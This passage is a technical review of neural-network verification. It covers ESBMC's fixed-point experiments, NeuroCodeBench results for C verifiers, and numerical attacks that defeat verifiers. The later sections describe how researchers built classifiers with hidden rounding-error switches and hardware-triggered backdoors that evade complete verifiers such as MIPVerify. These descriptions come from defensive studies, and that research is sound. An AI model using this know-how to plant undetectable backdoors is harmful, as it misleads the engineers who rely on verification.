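An example in the 2020 study by Sena and colleagues shows how wrap-around could change a classification. For a clean image of the letter "U", a network with the same layers gives −0.56 for the fifth output and −15.82 for the second. The fifth is the highest output, which is correct. In ⟨4,4⟩ with wrap-around, −15.82 becomes −15.82 + 16 = 0.18, so the second output would be the highest. A counterexample from such a program could result from overflow instead of rounding.

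The wrong format may affect only the images. In the tests at every word length, the vowel network starts at seven bits with no fractional bits, so its 8-bit format is ⟨7,1⟩. The violations in those tests at 8, 16 and 32 bits total 53, as in the table experiment, so both experiments probably used the same formats.

But the 7-bit results have their own problem, because in ⟨7,0⟩ a pixel between 0 and 1 can only become 0 or 1. The original images appear to be pure black and white, because the 2020 study gives the distance between "A" and "O" as 2.449, the square root of 6, which is the distance between two black-and-white images that differ in exactly six pixels.

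Changing a black or white pixel by up to 20 grey levels gives the same possible rounded values as changing it by up to 80. If the program rounds to nearest, neither change has any effect. If it rounds down, a white pixel can become 0 in both cases and a black pixel stays 0. L20 and L80 therefore contain the same quantized images and should get the same verdict. But for the letter "A" at 7 bits, ESBMC reported L20 as safe and found a violation in L80.

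Either the program did not scale and round its pixels as Sena and colleagues describe, or something else, possibly the interval bounds, differed between the two boxes. If Frama-C computed the bounds from the floating-point program, they were tighter for L20 than for L80 and could have excluded the violating execution only in the smaller box. The published verdicts cannot confirm this, but rerunning the 7-bit cases without the bounds would test it.

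### The aircraft networks, Marabou and Neurify

Sena and colleagues also compared ESBMC with Marabou and Neurify, two well-known verifiers of real-valued networks. They would have preferred verifiers for quantized networks, but found no reliable source code for repeating experiments with them. Marabou splits a problem into smaller ones at the network's ReLUs and solves them with a method related to linear programming. Neurify encloses each ReLU between straight lines and splits the ReLU in two when the enclosure is too loose.

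The test was property 1 of ACAS Xu, which sets an upper limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Sena and colleagues chose it because it causes the fewest timeouts in Marabou and Neurify. ESBMC and Neurify proved the property for all 45 networks, while Marabou proved it for 32 and timed out on 13. ESBMC was considerably faster than Marabou. Neurify used up to 22 processors and was faster than ESBMC in most cases, but with Neurify restricted to a single thread, ESBMC was faster on 24 of the 45 networks.

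These times are for different problems. Marabou and Neurify analysed the real-valued networks, while ESBMC analysed fixed-point programs in the format ⟨28,4⟩, which stores every weight as a multiple of 1/16. A weight of 0.05 becomes 0 if the program rounds down. In a 2022 presentation, Sena and colleagues warned that "this is not an equal contest" and called their comparison useful only as a qualitative result.

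The step is coarse because the integer part is large. Sena reports that Frama-C found an upper bound of 72,142,560 for one neuron, which requires 27 bits and a sign. In a 32-bit word, that leaves four bits for the fraction. The networks may never produce such a large number. Interval analysis ignores the relations between neurons, so its overestimates multiply from layer to layer. If each of six layers widened the interval twentyfold, the interval would end up 64 million times wider. A tighter analysis might have freed many bits for the fraction.

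Sena and colleagues also describe the networks as having six hidden layers of 300 neurons each, whereas the standard ACAS Xu networks have 50 neurons per hidden layer, or 300 in total.

The comparison also includes no property that the networks violate, so a tool that always returned "safe" would have been correct in all 45 cases. Rounding small weights to 0 could make this property easier to satisfy, because it only requires one score to stay below a limit. A property that holds for some of the networks and fails for others would have tested the accuracy of the verdicts as well as the speed.

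### The 2020 study

The earlier experiments used ESBMC 6.4.0 and C-like substitutes for Nvidia's libraries. In one of them, Sena and colleagues verified a classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 24 neurons and 10 outputs. Each of the ten properties set an upper limit on one output. Neurify proved all ten for the real-valued network, but ESBMC reported violations in every fixed-point format:

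| Format | Safe | Violated |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨2,2⟩ | 6 | 4 |
| ⟨4,4⟩ | 5 | 5 |
| ⟨8,8⟩ | 6 | 4 |
| ⟨16,16⟩ | 6 | 4 |

ESBMC declared one property safe in the two shorter formats, ⟨2,2⟩ and ⟨4,4⟩, although no output in either format can satisfy it. The property requires the first output to be at most −18.77, but the lowest representable number is −2 in ⟨2,2⟩ and −8 in ⟨4,4⟩. These results do not support Sena and colleagues' conclusion that their method detects violations caused by the word length.

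The program may have converted the limit to the same format as the output. With wrap-around, −18.77 becomes 1 or 1.25 in ⟨2,2⟩, depending on the rounding, and an output can easily stay below that. If so, ESBMC proved a different property from the intended one. It would have reported an overflow if the program had asserted that the limit fits into the format.

The results for ⟨8,8⟩ and ⟨16,16⟩ are more credible, and they agree on all ten properties. But the quantization step of ⟨16,16⟩ is only about 0.000015. Even if each of the 784 products in a first-layer neuron were off by a full step, the total error in their sum would be about 0.012. Rounding can therefore explain the four violations only if the limits are close to the network's exact outputs. Otherwise, the two tools must have analysed programs that differed in some other way.

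In the second experiment, Sena and colleagues searched for misclassified vowel images. They tested 21 combinations of an image and a permitted Euclidean distance from it, using the `-fixedbv` option, which in this study represented numbers in the format ⟨32,32⟩. ESBMC found counterexamples in 18 cases and timed out on the other 3. The runs took about 47 hours on average, ranging from about 4 hours to more than 5 days. Interval analysis made almost no difference to these times.

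MATLAB confirmed the counterexamples, but some may not be faults in the network. One property required the network to answer "O" for every image within a distance of 2.5 from a clean "O". A clean "A" is only 2.449 away, so even a perfect classifier would violate it. The experiment also produced no safe verdicts, so it tested whether ESBMC can find violations but not whether it can prove there are none.

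Sena and colleagues also used ESBMC to measure how thoroughly a set of images exercises the network. They applied four existing coverage measures, based on whether the difference between two images changes the sign or size of neuron values in neighbouring layers. The 200 training images did not reach the required 80% on any of the four measures. Interval analysis reduced the average time from about 25 to 15 minutes. They claim a speed-up of one order of magnitude in the introduction, but the published times show factors between 1.4 and 1.8.

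A year later, most runs took minutes instead of days. The speedup is hard to attribute to any single change, because the 2021 study used Yices, Frama-C and plain C code, and also replaced the distance limit with a box. With a box, the solver only has to compare values with constants instead of squaring 25 unknown differences.

### A later repetition

The Manchester dissertation from 2023 repeated parts of the experiment with ESBMC 7.2 and two newly trained networks. One has ten hidden neurons and classifies Iris flowers. The other has hidden layers of 12 and 5 neurons and recognises the Chinese characters for one, two and three in 5 × 5 pixel images. Both use ReLU, so the repetition does not test lookup tables for sigmoid and tanh.

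Yices was again the fastest solver, at 46 seconds, but its lead over Bitwuzla (56 seconds) and Boolector (58 seconds) was much smaller than in 2021. This is consistent with the suspicion that its earlier lead came from the arrays in the lookup tables, although the networks and tool versions also differed. Z3 again failed on the 8-bit and 16-bit networks.

Verification time rose with the number of bits, as it had for short words in 2021. For the smallest Iris boxes it went from 5 seconds at 4 bits to 49 seconds at 16 bits, with ups and downs in between. The verdicts on 21 properties also changed with the format:

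| Arithmetic | Safe | Violated or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, no fraction | 21 | 0 |
| 8 bits | 9 | 12 |
| 16 bits | 7 | 14 |
| 32 bits | 6 | 15 |
| Not quantized | 5 | 16 |

The dissertation concludes that short formats favour "safe" verdicts and that longer ones give results closer to the original network's. The second conclusion is uncertain because the table combines violations with runs that exceeded ten minutes. Longer formats generally took more time, so some of the decline from 9 to 5 may come from unfinished runs.

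The 4-bit result resembles the 6-bit Iris result from 2021 and is even harder to explain. The assertion in this test compares the predicted class with the true one, so a network that always gives the same answer can pass for only one of the three classes. The dissertation's conversion function drops the fractional part of each weight, so any weight between −1 and 1 becomes 0. All the weights in its printed code example are in that range. If the tested networks have similar weights, they could not have distinguished the classes, and at least some of the 21 "safe" verdicts must be wrong.

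## Testing the verifiers on programs with known answers

Rounding and lookup tables don't explain some odd verdicts in these experiments, such as "safe" for all three Iris species at 6 bits. A fault in the verifier could also produce a wrong verdict, even if the C model is faithful. Running the verifier on programs with known answers can reveal such faults.

*NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) contains 607 neural network programs with known answers. Manino and colleagues later expanded the collection to 912 programs as NeuroCodeBench 2.0. Every program is written in plain C and uses 32-bit floating-point arithmetic. The property to be verified holds in 450 of the 912 programs and fails in 462, so a tool that always gave the same answer would be right about half the time.

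### Where the answers come from

Each program carries a label, "safe" or "unsafe", from one of three sources:

| Source of the label | Programs | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | mathematical functions, activation functions, networks that approximate a polynomial | 134 | 77 |
| Construction | single layers and three kinds of specially built network | 191 | 179 |
| A competition for real-valued verifiers | control and probability networks | 125 | 206 |

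Brute force means running the program on every possible input, which is practical for a function of one single-precision number.

SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), shows why it is worth the effort. Over the real numbers it never decreases as x grows, but as the background section mentioned, it does decrease in single precision just above 15. The numbers there are d = 2^(−20) apart, while above 16 they are 2d apart, so the program often has to round x + 1. With s = 2^(−24), the gap between neighbouring results, the calculation goes as follows:

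| x | x + 1, exact | x + 1, rounded | SoftSign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + d | 16 + d | 16 | 0.9375 + s |
| 15 + 2d | 16 + 2d | 16 + 2d | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3d | 16 + 3d | 16 + 4d | 0.9375 − s |

The sums 16 + d and 16 + 3d each lie exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and the processor rounds to the one whose last bit is 0. It rounds 16 + d down and 16 + 3d up, so the result falls twice in a row. The program that asserts that SoftSign never decreases therefore has the label "unsafe", although the assertion holds over the real numbers.

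The polynomial networks also have a single input, between −2 and 3, so there are about 2.15 billion values to test. Manino and colleagues found the input with the largest approximation error for each of 16 networks and drew an interval of width 0.1 around it. They then wrote six properties that limit the error in that interval, three with a limit above the true maximum and three below it.

Networks with many inputs need a different method. One group of 96 programs starts from logical formulas, such as "(a or not b) and (b or c)", built to be either satisfiable or unsatisfiable. To build a satisfiable formula, Manino and colleagues assign true or false to each variable and add only clauses that this assignment makes true. To build an unsatisfiable one, they start from "a and not a" and repeatedly replace some clause C with the two clauses "C or k" and "C or not k", which can both be true only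 if C is true.

A ReLU network then evaluates the formula. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause is false. For "a or not b", the neuron is ReLU(b − a), which is 1 only if a = 0 and b = 1. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it equals 1 only if every clause is true. The second output is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all inputs, which is 0 only if every input is 0 or 1. The program asserts that the first output is never 1 while the second is 0, and this assertion fails exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Rounding is unlikely to make the known answer wrong, because each false clause lowers the first output by 1.

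Other labels assigned by construction are less reliable. Hopfield networks feed their output back into their input to correct wrong signs in a pattern. Manino and colleagues label these programs by running the two most extreme inputs and arguing that every other output lies in between because the network is monotone. However, half of the Hopfield networks use SoftSign, which is not monotone in single precision. If a property leaves no slack around the computed extremes, an output could violate it by a rounding step, making the "safe" label wrong. A third kind of network is mathematically guaranteed never to change its output by more than its input changes, but that guarantee also applies to real arithmetic, not floating-point arithmetic.

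The least well supported labels are the 125 "safe" ones from the competition for real-valued verifiers. Manino and colleagues checked the "unsafe" labels by running the known counterexamples on the translated C programs, and they dropped the two properties whose counterexamples no longer worked. They had no such test for the "safe" labels, so they had to assume that the earlier verifiers were right and that rounding had not introduced a violation. A tool that found a real violation caused by rounding in one of these programs would be marked wrong, though no verifier in the main experiment contradicted any of these labels.

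The first version of the benchmark also contained plain mistakes. In two programs for a lunar lander, the constants in the `assume` statements had lost their exponents, so no input could satisfy the statements. One program had the label "unsafe", although a program with no possible executions can't violate any property. A Hopfield network had the label "safe" because its output approaches 1, but for some inputs it doesn't reach 1. Manino and colleagues corrected these errors before the 2024 edition of SV-COMP.

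### What eight verifiers answered

Manino and colleagues ran eight verifiers with the settings their developers had chosen for SV-COMP 2024. Each verifier had 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program.

| Verifier | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | False safe verdicts | False alarms | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
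| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

On average, a verifier answered 11% of the programs correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the rest.

CBMC solved the most programs, 371, but 121 of its 426 reports of a violation were false alarms. PeSCo made fewer errors, but they were more dangerous, because 10 of the 34 programs it reported as safe were unsafe. All 10 were networks built from logical formulas, and these networks call no mathematical functions.

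ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Manino and colleagues warn that correct verdicts may include lucky guesses, but few of these can be luck, since ten guesses would all be right only about once in a thousand attempts. A verifier with an error rate of nearly 2% could still get all 162 right. The test was also not blind, because ESBMC's developers had seen the first 607 programs before the 2024 competition and could fix any faults those programs revealed. Manino and the four co-authors all work on ESBMC, although they ran the released version without changes.

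A very fast verdict is a useful warning sign. The verifiers returned nearly all of their wrong verdicts within the first few seconds, while their correct ones were spread over the whole 15 minutes.

### From single layers to whole networks

Success depended heavily on the size of the program:

| Programs | Number | CBMC: correct (wrong) | ESBMC: correct | Average correct, all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
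| Single layers | 86 | 69 (7) | 72 | 42% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 23 (33) | 27 | 25% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 22 (33) | 25 | 16% |
| Networks with bounded slope | 108 | 55 (0) | 16 | 10% |
| Networks built from logical formulas | 96 | 41 (24) | 16 | 8% |
| Polynomial networks | 96 | 45 (0) | 6 | 7% |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 36 (24) | 0 | 6% |
| Control networks | 296 | 80 (0) | 0 | 3% |
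| Probability networks | 35 | 0 (0) | 0 | 0% |

The single layers have only 2 to 10 inputs. The control and probability networks are also small for neural networks, with two or three hidden layers of 32 to 256 neurons each, but only CBMC solved any of them.

ESBMC reached its limit much earlier. Among the networks with bounded slope, it solved 10 with layers of width 4, which have 69 to 77 parameters. Every wider network it solved was unsafe, so it proved no network in this group with more than 77 parameters safe. It did better on the networks built from formulas, solving all the programs with five variables, the largest of which has 322 parameters. Those parameters are mostly small whole numbers such as −1, 0 and 1, which are easy to multiply by.

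For networks with more than about 6,000 parameters, ESBMC's memory use fell almost to zero. Manino and colleagues think it ran out of time while translating the program, before it had built a formula for the SMT solver. A faster solver would not help in those cases.

These limits don't apply directly to the experiments of Sena and colleagues, who proved properties of a sigmoid network with 310 weights. They used fixed-point arithmetic, which gives shorter formulas than floating point, and set no time limit. But in both sets of results, the practical limit for ESBMC was hundreds of weights, while the integer encodings described earlier handled hundreds of thousands.

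### Mathematical functions that mean different things

Of the 912 programs, 180 call functions such as `expf` and `tanhf` from the C math library. For these programs, the correct answer can depend on the library.

IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, requires addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square root to be correctly rounded, which normally means the result is the representable number closest to the exact value. It only recommends that a language provide the exponential, tanh and similar functions. The C99 standard leaves the accuracy of all its library functions to the implementation, though C23 follows IEEE 754 more closely. Manino and colleagues assumed correct rounding when they labelled their programs, and acknowledge that some labels may be wrong for a library that rounds differently.

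The verifiers handle this uncertainty differently. 2LS returns "unknown" as soon as it encounters one of these functions, and CPAchecker stops with an error. UAutomizer replaces the function with an approximation and reports in its log that it can't decide the property because of the approximation. CBMC lets most of them return an arbitrary number, sometimes within a sensible range, such as −1 to 1 for the cosine.

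A short program in the benchmark's code repository, emanino's *NeuroCodeBench 2.0*, calls `tanhf` on an arbitrary input other than NaN and asserts that the result is at most 1. If `tanhf` may return any number, a verifier can choose 2 and report a violation. Limiting the result to between −1 and 1 removes this false alarm, but a program asserting that tanh never decreases would still trigger one, because two calls may return unrelated values. Such a model is a very wide enclosure, which can cause false alarms but not false safe verdicts. All 121 of CBMC's errors were false alarms, which fits this pattern.

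Manino and colleagues then added the source code of the functions to the programs, so that the verifiers no longer had to guess. They tried two libraries. MUSL is a common C library whose results are accurate but not always correctly rounded. CORE-MATH rounds correctly, and researchers have formally verified its algorithms. The following figures are correct verdicts on all 912 programs, with wrong ones in brackets:

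| Verifier | No source code | With MUSL | With CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 (121) | 354 (25) | 375 (69) |
| Pinaka | 115 (82) | 123 (5) | 112 (24) |
| ESBMC | 162 (0) | 147 (3) | 131 (0) |
| PeSCo | 49 (10) | 46 (45) | 48 (10) |
| CPAchecker | 37 (0) | 46 (17) | 39 (0) |
| UAutomizer | 36 (12) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

MUSL removed most of the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka. CBMC still raised 25, many of them probably on the networks built from logical formulas, where it had previously raised 24 false alarms that involved no mathematical functions. When Manino and colleagues ran the counterexamples for those 24, the outputs did not violate the property.

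Adding the library's source code did not make larger problems solvable. On the 180 programs that call the library, CBMC gave 169 verdicts, right or wrong, without the source code, but only 57 with MUSL and 120 with CORE-MATH. With the source code, the verifier has to reason about every line of `expf` instead of skipping the call. CORE-MATH often computes in double precision and then rounds to single, and Manino and colleagues think this is why CPAchecker and PeSCo gained less from it.

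Other tools did worse with the source code. PeSCo's wrong verdicts rose from 10 to 45, and 27 of these were false safe verdicts. CPAchecker, which had made no mistakes, raised 17 false alarms. ESBMC raised three, which is odd because it already uses parts of MUSL internally. A verifier can therefore analyse a function incorrectly even when it has the function's exact code.

The choice of library also affects which devices a verdict applies to. A proof with MUSL's `tanhf` applies to a device that runs the same code. If the program uses a lookup table instead, it makes no call to the mathematical library, so the verdict doesn't depend on that choice. This is an advantage of the tables that Sena and colleagues use, apart from any gain in speed.

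### ESBMC's record since 2018

SV-COMP archives the verifiers from each year, so Manino and colleagues could run nine editions of ESBMC on the same 912 programs:

| Competition year | Correct | False safe verdicts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 |
| 2019 | 170 | 34 | 89 |
| 2020 | 166 | 34 | 89 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
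| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

In 2022 ESBMC declared 234 of the 462 unsafe programs safe, and 40% of all its "safe" verdicts were false. It also gave twice as many correct verdicts as before, so without the known answers its results would have looked like progress.

ESBMC's developers attribute the jump to a faulty implementation of k-induction, a method for proving programs with loops that are too long to unroll. The method checks that a property holds in the first k rounds of a loop, then tries to prove that if it holds for any k rounds in a row, it also holds in the next one. If both steps succeed, the property holds for any number of rounds. An error in the second step can turn a failed proof into a "safe" verdict. They report that the fault remained in the tool until the first version of NeuroCodeBench exposed it in 2023, but do not say exactly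 what the mistake was.

The 2024 entry, which *ESBMC v7.4* (2023) describes, made no errors but solved far fewer programs. The 2025 version solved more but made errors again, wrongly declaring ten programs safe. The 2026 version again made no errors, but it gave only 114 correct verdicts and timed out on 798 programs. One year's results don't reliably predict the next version's, so an engineer who relies on ESBMC needs to test the exact version in use.

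The competition's own results are more favourable. In the results of SV-COMP (2026), one of ESBMC's two entries scored highest in the floating-point category, with 1,009 of a possible 2,371 points. CPAchecker scored 824, UAutomizer 757, Pinaka −351 and CBMC −785. Under the scoring rules in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026), a correct "safe" verdict earns 2 points and a correct violation 1, while a false alarm loses 16 and a false "safe" verdict loses 32. CBMC must therefore have given at least 25 wrong verdicts. CBMC and Pinaka took part as inactive tools, without a team to fix problems beforehand.

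Under these rules, declaring a program safe raises a tool's expected score only if the tool is right more than 94% of the time. In the floating-point category, this penalty is the only safeguard against wrong "safe" verdicts, because tools there don't have to supply evidence that another program could check. ESBMC's high score in the category is also weak evidence of how well it verifies neural networks, since many of the 1,400 programs come from other sources and 114 correct verdicts on NeuroCodeBench would earn at most 173 points.

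### What this means for fixed-point programs

Sena and colleagues obtained their results in 2021 with ESBMC 6.6.0. ESBMC's competition version from that year declared 153 of the NeuroCodeBench programs safe and was wrong about 34 of them, or 22%. This error rate is a reason to doubt the 94 "safe" verdicts in their table experiment, but it doesn't prove any of them wrong.

ESBMC's floating-point tests and the runs by Sena and colleagues use different parts of the tool. The tests use the option `--floatbv`, as in *An Efficient Floating-Point Bit-Blasting API for Verifying C Programs* (2020), while Sena and colleagues used `-fixedbv` and functions that compute with integers. Their programs read sigmoid and tanh from tables instead of calling the mathematical library, and a feedforward network has no loops that require k-induction. Faults in ESBMC's handling of floating-point arithmetic, the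 mathematical library or k-induction would therefore not have affected their verdicts. Both kinds of run share the steps that read the C code, simplify it, remove irrelevant parts and model arrays, so a fault in those steps could affect either.

The "safe" verdicts are the main ones in doubt, because the counterexamples were confirmed in MATLAB. The Manchester dissertation's results are also in doubt, because it used version 7.2, which is older than the error-free 7.4. Rerunning both sets of programs with a newer version would be a simple way to check the verdicts, though a timeout wouldn't show whether a verdict was right.

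NeuroCodeBench can't replace that check, because it contains no fixed-point programs and no networks with lookup tables. The 2023 paper left quantized networks to future work, and version 2.0 still covers only floating point. But known answers are easier to get for short fixed-point formats than for floating point, because there are far fewer possible inputs. In the 8-bit format of the Iris network, each of the four measurements can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which makes 5^4 = 625 possible inputs. An ordinary computer could run the C program on all of them in a moment and check all 27 verdicts. The puzzling 6-bit format has only 16 inputs. Even at 16 bits, a box that extends 1% of the range in each direction contains only about 200,000 inputs, so brute force could test ESBMC on the same kind of program that Sena and colleagues gave it, including the lookup tables.

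## Verified networks that fail when they are run

A verifier can work as designed and still wrongly report that a network is safe if the deployed program computes something slightly different from the model it checked. Several research groups have deliberately constructed such failures. Two of them attacked MIPVerify, which encodes a real-valued ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program. MIPVerify is complete, so in theory it decides every robustness property correctly.

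### Searching for images on which a proof fails

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard leave the network unchanged and look for images that break the proof. Their search has three steps:

1. Darken a test image, calling MIPVerify each time, until the image is only just robust. Reducing its brightness by another ten-millionth would change the verdict.
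2. Use MIPVerify to find the image within the permitted distance on which the correct class has the smallest lead. In real arithmetic this lead is positive, but barely.
3. Change the pixels of that image in random steps of at most 0.0000002 until rounding errors in the network's own arithmetic make the lead negative.

They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. They ran each network with five PyTorch implementations of convolution on 32 images from its collection, for 320 cases in total. The search succeeded in 82 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

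The search deliberately moves each image to the point where the proof barely holds, so these numbers do not measure how often a proof fails in ordinary use. Jia and Rinard also tried CROWN, an incomplete verifier that overestimates how much the output can change. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, so its imprecision worked as a safety margin.

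Making CROWN give a wrong result also required designing the network. CROWN calculates that one score is always 0, and the rival score is fixed at 0.0000001. A rounding error larger than that determines the class, and such errors occurred in all five implementations.

### Networks built around a rounding error

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues built a network around the sum ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2^54. In double precision, the result is 1 if the program adds the 1 last, but 0 if it adds the 1 to ω first, because rounding then removes the 1. The deployed network adds the 1 last, but the solvers inside MIPVerify rearrange the calculation and miss the behaviour that a result of 1 triggers.

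MIPVerify failed to find the existing violation in all 8,500 combinations of parameters tested with three solvers, Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK. A weight of 2^54 is easy to notice, but it can be replaced by smaller weights across several layers. For example, twenty weights of about 6.5 multiply to 2^54. The attack still worked in more than 90% of cases when the weight was spread over 20 or 50 layers.

Zombori and colleagues then added the switch to an MNIST classifier. If the top left pixel is slightly brighter than usual, the network's answer increases by one. This change is within the permitted distance for every test image, so an attacker could cause an error on all of them. MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of the images were open to attack, the same as for the original network.

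Zombori and colleagues defend against this attack by randomly changing each weight by up to a billionth of its size. The classifier's accuracy stays at 98.11%, but the two huge terms no longer cancel exactly, which permanently disables the switch in about half of the attempts. In the other attempts, MIPVerify detects the problem on 98.3% of the test images. The defence works only against this construction, and they expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

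Szász and colleagues used the computing environment to trigger a network's hidden behaviour, so the input needs no special pattern. The order of additions or the precision of the arithmetic can activate this behaviour, according to Murray's summary of their work in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026). Szász and colleagues built networks that provably mislead every theoretically sound verifier they knew of.

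Rounding the verifier's own bounds outwards doesn't solve this problem if the verifier and the device add in different orders. Slides from the car-parts supplier Continental (2026) illustrate this with a sum whose exact value is 2^53 + 2. Adding 2^53, 1 and 1 in double precision reproduces their figures:

| Order of additions | Device's result | Verifier's interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 to 2^53 + 4 |
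| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | exactly 2^53 + 2 |

If the verifier uses the second order and the device uses the first, the device's result lies outside the verifier's interval. The slides announce two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that can bound these errors. A publication was in preparation as of February 2026.

### How far machines differ without an attacker

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, studied the differences that arise in normal use. In one example, a clothing classifier recognises a shirt with a confidence of 0.98742348 on two Intel processors and 0.98742346 on an AMD processor. All other classes together have a confidence below 0.013, so "shirt" leads by at least 0.97, almost 50 million times the difference between the processors.

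The network can give different labels on the same processors for an image at the decision boundary. For one such image, it output "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011 on the Intel processors and "coat" with 0.49999996 on the AMD processor. The numerical difference is still only about a ten-millionth, but it changes the label because the top class leads by a similarly small margin.

In their main experiment, Schlögl and colleagues used TensorFlow to run the same networks on the same inputs on 75 machines. They got up to 26 different outputs for a single network and input. Each of the 64 machines without a graphics chip gave the same output every time, but outputs differed between machines. The main cause was how many numbers a processor handles with one instruction, which changes how it groups the terms of a sum. The number of processor cores also mattered.

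Graphics chips were less predictable, and 39 of 99 outputs varied between runs on the same chip. When TensorFlow starts, it times several convolution algorithms and picks the fastest for each layer. Small delays elsewhere in the computer can change which one it picks. One Nvidia P100 produced four different outputs in 33 runs with the same network and image.

The predicted class rarely changed, though one measurement suggests much larger differences. Schlögl and colleagues counted how many leading binary digits two results share, and for very large convolutions the lowest count was zero. They interpret this as a difference of at least a factor of two. But the count can also be zero for nearly equal numbers, such as 0.99999994 and 1, because their stored binary digits are all ones and all zeros, respectively.

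Newer chips show differences of a similar size. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) added up 10,000 products of 0.01 and 0.01, whose exact sum is 1. An Nvidia A100 returned about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905. According to *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026), a language model's raw scores also depend on the hardware and software that run it, although the effect on the response is usually imperceptible. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) applies the same reasoning to medical images, where a numerical difference is harmless if the top answer leads by a large margin.

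An attacker can remove that margin. Möller and colleagues altered image classifiers so that a chosen image lay almost on the decision boundary, then adjusted the rounding until two graphics chips gave different answers. This succeeded in at least 94% of attempts for every pair of chips except one, which computed identical results. The altered networks kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. Attackers can also design the input instead of altering the network. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, describes images that a network classifies differently depending on whether it uses Intel's or Nvidia's mathematical library.

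### What the C source settles

Many of these attacks depend on choices that a network file leaves open, such as the order of additions. C code specifies more of these choices, since `a + b + c` means `(a + b) + c` and each variable has a declared type. A C verifier analysing the network by Zombori and colleagues would therefore add the 1 in the same place as the program, and in principle it would find the hidden switch. However, their MNIST network is far larger than those for which ESBMC has produced proofs.

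The compiler can still change the arithmetic. GCC and Clang have an option called `-ffast-math`, which allows them to treat floating-point numbers almost like real numbers. Take this line, with `s` equal to 2^24:

```c
float c = (s + 1.0f) - s;
```

As written, the expression gives 0, but with `-ffast-math` the compiler may simplify it to 1. A verifier that follows the source would then prove a property of a program in which `c` is 0, while the device computes 1.

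`-ffast-math` also lets the compiler assume that NaN never occurs. It may then replace the safety test `!(y >= 2.52f)` with `y < 2.52f`, which misses NaN. An engineer who wants the proof to apply should leave this option off. GCC may also fuse a multiplication and an addition in its default mode, which changes the rounding, and `-ffp-contract=off` prevents this.

Results can still differ even if the compiler follows the source exactly. Some processors can replace extremely small floating-point numbers with 0. Murray found that TensorFlow's single-precision code does this and ran the networks with NumPy instead to avoid it. A different math library can also change the results, and if the program passes its matrix multiplications to the chip manufacturer's library, the C source no longer determines the order of additions.

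### Why integer code is easier to reproduce

Integer sums that fit into the type are exact in any order, so a processor gets the same result whether it adds a neuron's products one at a time, eight at a time or on four cores. Integer arithmetic would therefore remove the main causes of the differences that Schlögl and colleagues measured between processors.

Jia and Rinard propose a way to get the same benefit on floating-point hardware. If every activation and weight is a multiple of 1/64, for example, then every exact product, and so every exact sum, is a multiple of 1/4096. If the hardware's total error is below 1/8192, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/4096 restores the exact sum. Different machines then agree, even if their errors before rounding differ.

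The C language leaves some integer operations open, though, and fixed-point code uses several of them:

| Operation | Rule in C | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right shift of a negative number | the compiler decides | −1457 >> 6 is usually −23, but 67,108,841 if a 32-bit shift fills with zeros |
| Signed overflow | undefined | the compiler may delete a check such as `a + 1 < a` |
| Width of `int` | the compiler decides, at least 16 bits | a product may fit on a desktop computer but overflow on a small chip |
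| Converting a number that is too large to a narrower signed type | the compiler decides | 200 usually becomes −56 in 8 bits |
| Converting a `float` that is too large to an integer | undefined | 3 billion typically becomes the largest 32-bit integer on Arm and the smallest on x86 |

A verified network can produce large errors when `int` is narrower on the device than the verifier assumes. In the 16-bit format ⟨6,10⟩, the program stores 2 as 2048 and 3 as 3072. Their integer product is 6,291,456, and shifting it right by ten places gives 6144, which represents 6. If `int` has only 16 bits and the code does not convert the numbers to a wider type first, the multiplication overflows. The low 16 bits of the product are all zero, so the device will typically compute 2 × 3 = 0. A verifier that assumes a 32-bit `int` would not detect this overflow.

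If a verifier proves that an undefined operation never happens, the compiler's handling of it doesn't matter, so ESBMC's overflow checks are important even for a property that concerns only the network's output. When an operation's result depends on the compiler, the user has to either give the verifier the same settings as the device's compiler or avoid the operation. Types such as `int32_t` fix the integer width, and division followed by a correction for negative numbers can replace the right shift.

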